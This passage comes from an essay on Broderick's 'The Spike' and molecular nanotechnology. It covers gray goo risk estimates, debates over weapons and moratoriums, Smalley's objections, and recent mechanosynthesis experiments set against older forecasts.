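In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) objected to describing that world at all. He enjoyed the book and called it "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he thought was the most anyone could hope for in a book about the future. But he complained that Broderick kept writing about life after the Singularity in human terms. He wrote that people can't work out what it will be like and don't need to, since their future selves can deal with it. He thought the book's material on the near future was worth discussing, but that the rest covered things that "aren't really our concern", and that people should be working out how to get to the Singularity.

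Clemmensen pointed out that if knowledge grows exponentially or faster, most of the change that produces the Singularity will happen in the last year before it, so nobody can sensibly predict it ten years ahead. Broderick found this persuasive and called his own project "both quixotic and impossible".

The second half is harder to accept, because people deciding whether to build something need some idea of what it will do. But Yudkowsky's division raises a problem for the gift economy. Porter imagined a "haywire period" after the first assemblers, when matter compilers would spread through society and most people would perhaps quit their jobs. It might last for months or only weeks, until the first fast minds of roughly human level took charge. A gift economy would hardly have time to start. Broderick's economics would work only with at least several years between cheap mints and superintelligence,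 and the faster he expected each technology to produce the other, the shorter that gap would be.

### Gray goo

The best-known danger of assemblers doesn't involve intelligence. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that machines able to build everything ribosomes can, and more, might outcompete living things. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and leave animals with nothing to eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. The machines needn't be gray or gooey, but the name was a reminder that they could be superior in evolutionary terms and still have no value.

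The speed comes from doubling, because each copy also makes copies. Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours the population doubles 36 times, to 2³⁶ or about 68.7 billion, which matches Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion". If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

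His more startling figures are also right. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so the replicators would weigh a tonne after 66 doublings, or about 18 hours. They would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, or about 38 hours. As Drexler noted, they would run out of raw material long before that. The arithmetic assumes unlimited raw material and energy, and the dispute is over how soon they would run short.

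Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. Engineers could limit each replicator to a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also give it several copies of its instructions, so it would correct errors instead of evolving. The public would get limited assemblers that made only approved products. Inventors would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Each would contain a charge that burned the contents if anyone broke in.

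None of this would stop somebody who built an unrestricted assembler independently. Drexler proposed "active shields" for that case, swarms of defensive machines that would work like white blood cells. Enthusiasts called such machines "blue goo", after the police. The 1997 index lists both terms and gives two pages for the "Gray Goo Catastrophe".

A dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a shield against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Drexler admitted that this would probably create a period of danger. He hoped that whoever built the first assemblers would have a large temporary lead and would use automated engineering systems to design a shield. If those systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could do a million years' work in one. Drexler's best protection against gray goo therefore depends on something close to superintelligence,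 which Broderick feared for his own reasons.

### How the worry changed

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, made the first serious attempt to quantify the danger. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing stopped them, its descendants could convert the world's living matter into more replicators in about two hours.

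Several things would slow the replicators down. They would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point if they drifted at 10 metres a second, although an attacker could release them in many places at once. The replicators might also have to wait for scarce elements, especially sulphur. Heat is a more general limit. Freitas assumed that they would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. They would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, and working faster would make them hotter and easier to detect. He concluded that people would have time to respond, and that gray goo was very unlikely to arise by accident because it would be hard to design.

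Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed Freitas's figures but disagreed with his conclusion. The 20-month figure assumes that the goo consumes the planet undetected, but Finney thought people would notice if New York were destroyed. In Freitas's faster scenario, the goo heats the Earth more and takes about seven months. Finney pointed out that this estimate assumed very inefficient machines. Plants release only about 38 megajoules per kilogram, and a replicator that released 10 megajoules per kilogram would cut the time to about three weeks.

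The proposed defence was far more advanced than the attack. Freitas calculated that 10²¹ tiny robots could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney doubted that anyone could build such a system while the attackers were still using machines less efficient than grass.

One of Freitas's own examples supports Finney. Airborne replicators could feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight until they blocked out the sun. If people didn't notice the replicators until they blocked 1 percent of the light, about three and a half hours would remain before they blocked all of it. Better dust monitors might give more warning, but detection alone wouldn't remove the replicators.

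Phoenix and Drexler changed the argument in 2004 with the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Earlier designs had used swarms of tiny replicators, but Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. He now pictured a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. Nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult extra work of making a machine that could feed itself in the wild. Drexler now called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and said he had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared people would be too excited by the benefits to think about the risks.

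This convincingly answers the fear of an accident, because a printer can't escape into the wild, but it doesn't address the risk of somebody making gray goo deliberately. Drexler accepted that physical law doesn't forbid that. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while companies and countries competed.

### Weapons for governments, and for everyone else

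Broderick had already put more weight on deliberate use. In 2000 he worried about secret national programmes and a new balance of terror. *Engines of Creation* explains why that balance might be worse than the nuclear one. A country with the first replicating assemblers could have huge numbers of them within days and use them to make weapons it had designed in advance. Inspectors might find reactors and missiles, but not a microscopic machine. Each side would have to guess what the other had, and might be tempted to attack before it fell behind.

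In a reply to Finney, a mailing-list member similarly argued that the first nanotechnology weapons would probably be things like diamond-hard jet fighters, followed by nuclear weapons grown in vats, and that the world would have to survive those before it had to worry about goo. A later review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, also takes conventional weapons more seriously than gray goo. It warns that a very small manufacturing base could make new weapons quickly and cheaply, but calls it highly uncertain whether gray goo is possible at all.

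Joy was more worried about individuals. He wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology share a dangerous feature: "A bomb is blown up only once – but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new weapons might require only knowledge. Broderick shared this fear, and wrote in The Futurist in 2006 that cheap copying could narrow the gap between rich and poor, but only if people found a way to stop portable factories from supplying lethal weapons to "any child or psychopath".

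Broderick suggested that each household mint could contain a human-level AI without human consciousness to prevent misuse. Leaving out consciousness would presumably avoid imprisoning a person in the machine. This guard could be more flexible than a list of banned objects, since it might recognise that several harmless-looking parts fit together into a weapon. But it would have to stop the mint from making another mint without a guard, because a single unguarded mint could start spreading copies of itself. The plan also requires human-level AI to arrive before household mints or at about the same time.

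Broderick's third fear was that superintelligences might use matter for their own ends, even if they didn't hate people. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on how this could happen through an ordinary market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and push prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments might hold this off for a long time by taxing the robots to support everyone else. Broderick's guaranteed income would work similarly, but it would depend on superintelligences continuing to pay their taxes.

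### Are the risks worth taking?

Hughes (2007) wrote in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's solution was to "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies. The ETC Group, a watchdog organisation, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Broderick answered Joy that the risks were worth taking, though he wanted a public debate and was open to moratoriums.

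Drexler had argued against a general ban in 1986. He reasoned that biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps, many of them medically useful, so there is no obvious place to stop, and nobody could be sure that a hidden laboratory wasn't still working. If only the democracies stopped, a more repressive country might build assemblers first. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, added that a ban would mainly slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise build defences. Joy objected to the defences as well, with some reason, since a shield that covered the whole planet would itself be a vast population of machines designed to attack things.

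These arguments are much stronger against permanent relinquishment than against a pause. Drexler wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people were ready for them, and Broderick's position seems close to that. Even with a pause, governments might continue the work in secret after public laboratories stopped, a risk Broderick had identified. If Yudkowsky was right about software, a moratorium on assemblers wouldn't prevent the Spike, since a self-improving program could run on computers people already owned.

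## How do these expectations compare with what has been built?

Nobody had built a molecular assembler by December 2026. The last chapter of *The Spike* gives several dates for the technology, and most have passed.

| Who expected it | What they expected | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyvex | Preliminary results | 2010 | Partly met: by then it could remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon |
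| Drexler, in 1995 | Nanotechnology | 2015 | Missed |
| Merkle | Assemblers | 2020 at the latest | Missed |
| Broderick | The Spike | 2030, or 2050 at the latest | Still open |

Drexler meant assemblers when he forecast nanotechnology. His forecast looks better if the word covers anything with very small parts, since many such products were on sale by 2015. His wider range of dates in *Engines of Creation*, 1996 to 2036, has ten years left.

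Broderick was more patient than some of his sources. In his draft for the revised edition, he wrote that nobody expected "K-Mart assemblers to arrive overnight". He also considered a future in which nanotechnology advances no further than MEMS, though he thought it unlikely.

The products people can buy roughly match that future. Phones contain MEMS motion sensors, and Atomic Machines has named its manufacturing system the "Matter Compiler". As of October 2026 the system worked at the scale of micrometres, so it is closer to a MEMS factory than to Broderick's anything box. Laboratories, including the one that Zyvex set up, have gone much further.

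### What Zyvex made

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by 2004 Zyvex was developing "microscale assemblers" out of MEMS with Honeywell and two universities, partly with US government money. That March, Von Ehr announced a ten-year plan, running to 2014, to build a molecular assembler. He admitted that the company had been forced to revise an earlier, more ambitious plan.

The company had decided that picking up molecules and putting them in place would not work until it had dependable tools made with molecular precision. In the meantime it chose a method that uses a machine to select where atoms will go and a chemical reaction to add them. The method starts with a silicon crystal covered in a single layer of hydrogen atoms. The tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can pass a tiny electric current to a chosen spot, removes the hydrogen wherever the engineers want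 to build. They then let in a gas that reacts only with the bare silicon, which adds a layer there, and repeat the process.

Randall, Ballard and colleagues presented this work in *Atomic Precision Fabrication Using Patterned Si Atomic Layer Epitaxy* at a conference in October 2010. By then the laboratory could remove 50 hydrogen atoms a second, according to Innovation Toronto's *Manufacturing With Every Atom in Its Proper Place May Be Coming Soon*. John Randall of Zyvex Labs expected that within seven years the company would sell tools with ten tips that removed more than a million a second. He expected these tools to add silicon for about $2,000 per cubic micrometre. That volume contains about 48 billion atoms, but a gram of silicon at the same price would cost about $860 trillion. The price might be acceptable for an electronic device that needs only a few atoms in exactly the right place,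 but it is far too high for making furniture.

AIwire's *Zyvex Labs Announces Sub-Nanometer Resolution Lithography System* (2022) reported that Zyvex Labs had announced a commercial system in September 2022. Its finest mark is 0.768 nanometres wide. According to Zyvex Labs' *ZyvexLitho1*, the system reads a design file, aligns the pattern with the rows of atoms in the crystal and automatically removes the hydrogen in units of four surface silicon atoms. The design file and atomic precision would have pleased Broderick, but the machine only removes hydrogen. More recently, Owen, Fuchs and colleagues applied the technique to masks for stamping patterns onto chips in *Fabrication of Atomically-precise Nanoimprint Masks by STM Lithography*.

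Zyvex split into several companies in 2007, and one of them went into materials, including plastics containing carbon nanotubes. The plan Broderick described in 2000 was for a machine that would bond nanotubes into beams, which was evidently a harder business than mixing them into resin.

Broderick was right that a company could support itself on the early stages of the path. He also assumed that each stage would lead to the next, but here that mostly did not happen. Better composites do not help anyone place an atom, and the lithography system was not developed from the MEMS grippers that Zyvex started with.

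### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Many chemists thought the last stage was impossible, and some were scornful. A newspaper story shared by the Foresight Institute quoted Smalley on "the silly side of nanotechnology". In the same story, Whitesides said nobody could build a self-replicating robot of any size, let alone a microscopic one.

*Mechanosynthesis*, a Biostasis article for people interested in cryonics, summarises Smalley's two specific objections. The first, "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the one that moves, and a machine would have to control all of them at once. The machine's fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. The second, "sticky fingers", was that a tool holding a reactive atom has bonded with it and may be unable to let go at the right moment.

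Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. A tool would carry a reactive group already bonded to it, and the tool's shape and path would favour one reaction over the others. The release would also be a chemical reaction, in which the bond to the tool breaks and the bond to the workpiece holds. When they argued about this in 2003, they had no experiment that could settle it.

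### Eighteen carbon atoms

Much better evidence appeared between December 2025 and June 2026, in three papers from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three. The company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. The tip is hard to use as a chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and their arrangement can change during the work. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving part is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. They heat it to 1,200°C until its top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres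 across, which serves as the workpiece.

The tools are molecules standing on the opposite surface. Each has a rigid cage for a body, three legs that bond to the silicon below, and a head of two carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. An upright molecule is much sharper than the terrace, so when the terrace passes over it, the molecule acts as the microscope's tip and images the terrace. The same molecule can then react with the spot it has just imaged.

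To remove a hydrogen atom, the researchers raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, leaving a very reactive carbon atom at the end of the tool. They line this atom up with the hydrogen they want to remove, set the voltage to zero and push the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, they pull back, take another image and try again 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the distance between the tool's two carbon atoms.

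Pushing the tool and the silicon together triggers the reaction. In Barrera and colleagues' calculations, the hydrogen atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the tool than on the silicon, but while the two are far apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps it on the silicon. The experiment runs at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where heat supplies thousands of times less energy than that. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier shrinks to nothing and the hydrogen moves to the tool.

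*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same tool to add atoms. The researchers first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms with a voltage pulse, leaving two reactive spots. The tool's carbon bonded to one of them. When they pulled the tool away, the bond between its cage and its head broke, and the two carbon atoms stayed behind and settled across both spots. This is close to the worked example Drexler gave Smalley, except that the tool was pulled straight away without a twist.

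The researchers placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. The pairs are bonded to the silicon and not to one another. They also stacked one pair on another to make a chain of four carbon atoms, then built two such chains side by side. In the third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, without the hydrogen.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
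|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

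The redesigned tool has shorter legs and a carbon atom where the first one had germanium. The stronger bond stops the head from coming off, so the tool pulls a silicon atom out of the surface instead. It worked in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain. A tool that failed nearly 2 percent of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of succeeding 163 times in a row. Blue and colleagues used the tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed that too.

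These results are excellent for chemistry but poor for manufacturing. At the rates in the table, all four steps needed for the two side-by-side chains would succeed about 70 percent of the time. Without error correction along the way, a structure needing 100 placements at 93 percent each would come out perfect about once in 900 attempts. A 7 percent failure rate is about 66,000 times the rate Zyvex planned for its first machine.

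The gap in speed is larger still. The researchers take a new image after every approach, so one placement a second would be a very generous estimate. At that rate, the apparatus would be a billion times slower than the first Zyvex assembler and a thousand times slower than one of that machine's manipulators. The tools are also a problem, because each molecule can deliver its carbon only once, and the researchers then move to a fresh one. Chemists make these molecules in flasks, but an assembler that copied itself would have to make or reload its own.

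### Who won the argument with Smalley?

Biostasis concludes that the experiments strongly support Drexler, and that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than prohibitions. People who hope that molecular machines will repair frozen bodies have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right on the narrow question, because a tool working in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, carried carbon to a chosen place and released it.

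The failures still show the difficulties Smalley described, though. On bare silicon, the first tool often kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the workpiece, an extreme case of the "sticky fingers" problem. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond they wanted to break and the bond they wanted to keep have almost the same strength, so the calculation could not reliably predict which would break. Covering the surface with hydrogen largely solved the problem. On that surface, the success rate was lowest when a finished carbon chain already stood next to the target, possibly because the tool or the new chain bonded to the existing chain by mistake. Such crowding could get much worse inside a solid three-dimensional part, which nobody has yet tried to build.

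### Why did it take so long?

Drexler blamed politics, at least in part. He said that assemblers became a taboo subject in US research funding, as nanotechnology programmes spent their money on chemistry and materials and avoided self-copying machines. The remarks by Smalley and Whitesides suggest that a grant application for work on assemblers might have fared badly.

The taboo can't have been complete. Government money supported Zyvex's microscale assemblers in 2003, although MEMS were a safer subject than molecules. The Department of Energy's *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (2019) listed about $1.5 million of federal money for a project led by Zyvex Labs, under a programme whose stated aims included "automated, programmable, atomically precise manufacturing using positional assembly". That is nearly Drexler's language. But this funding came more than fifteen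 years after the quarrel, and $1.5 million is a small sum for a new industry.

Richard Jones, the physicist who had doubted that soft machines could build hard ones, thinks politics explains little of the slow progress in molecular nanotechnology. In *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines, he points out that science has no central authority and that a scientist can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong. The quarrel was also mostly American, and he asks why nobody in China had built the technology if it were easy.

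Jones gives more weight to practical difficulty. In 2005 he listed six problems facing Drexler's machines, and he does not think researchers have made much progress on them since. He also suspects that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from the cell. The inside of a cell is warm and wet, and molecules constantly knock each other about. Surfaces stick together, and water is so thick at that scale that nothing coasts. Living things exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and molecules that change shape, and Jones argues that rigid gears and arms are the wrong design for them.

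This is a strong argument against robots in the bloodstream. It is weaker against factories, because a factory doesn't have to be warm or wet, and the Ottawa group avoided the problem by working in a vacuum near absolute zero. The group's history also gives some support to the funding explanation. A private owner and the Canadian government paid for work that few American agencies wanted, and it produced results. But the company's predecessor was already at work in 2008, and the group didn't report an X made of 18 carbon atoms until 2026. More money would have brought that date forward, but probably not to 2015.

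### The biological route

Jones's examples of success come from biotechnology, which Broderick listed as a separate path to the Spike. One is DNA nanotechnology, which the chemist Ned Seeman founded. The four bases of DNA pair in a fixed way, so a designer can control which of many short strands stick together, and where, by choosing their sequences. When mixed in water, the strands bind to each other and form the planned shape without any machine to place them.

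The method gets round the problem of speed because vast numbers of copies form in the same tube at once, but the structures have to be made mostly of DNA. Jones says the field has reached laboratory demonstrations but not mass use. His best example of mass use is the packaging that carries messenger RNA into cells in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines, which assembles itself and responds to its surroundings but resembles a mint only in size.

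Drexler's own route began with protein design, the part of his plan that AI has changed most. Specialised programs can now design new proteins to order, and by late 2026 general-purpose AI models could also help. This makes the first step much easier, but nobody has taken the later step from protein machines to machines that build in diamond or ceramic.

### AI came first

In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Broderick had also thought that AI might have to wait for nanotechnology. Instead, AI has improved enormously on conventionally manufactured chips, while assemblers remain only designs. AI is now helping with molecular work, rather than the reverse. In September 2026, for instance, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported using AI to guide the placement of molecules.

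Jones describes a common Silicon Valley view that artificial general intelligence will soon solve the remaining problems of molecular nanotechnology, along with everything else. The Ottawa experiments make this more plausible. Blue and colleagues turned an unreliable tool into a very reliable one mainly by changing one atom in its cage, and a huge number of other molecules must be worth trying. AI could search through them, recognise from an image whether a reaction has worked, and run the microscope all night.

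Jones doubts that this will be enough. He writes that a sufficiently capable AI might get past politics if that had been the only obstacle, but it is not clear that AI will help if Drexler's design rests on the wrong lessons from biology. His argument applies mainly to Drexler's hard machines. An AI could follow Jones's reasoning and design soft machines instead, and protein design suggests that it would be good at this. The slow part of making the hard machines is now the physical work of building a microscope with a million tools that work at once and can be reloaded, and testing it at a few degrees above absolute zero.
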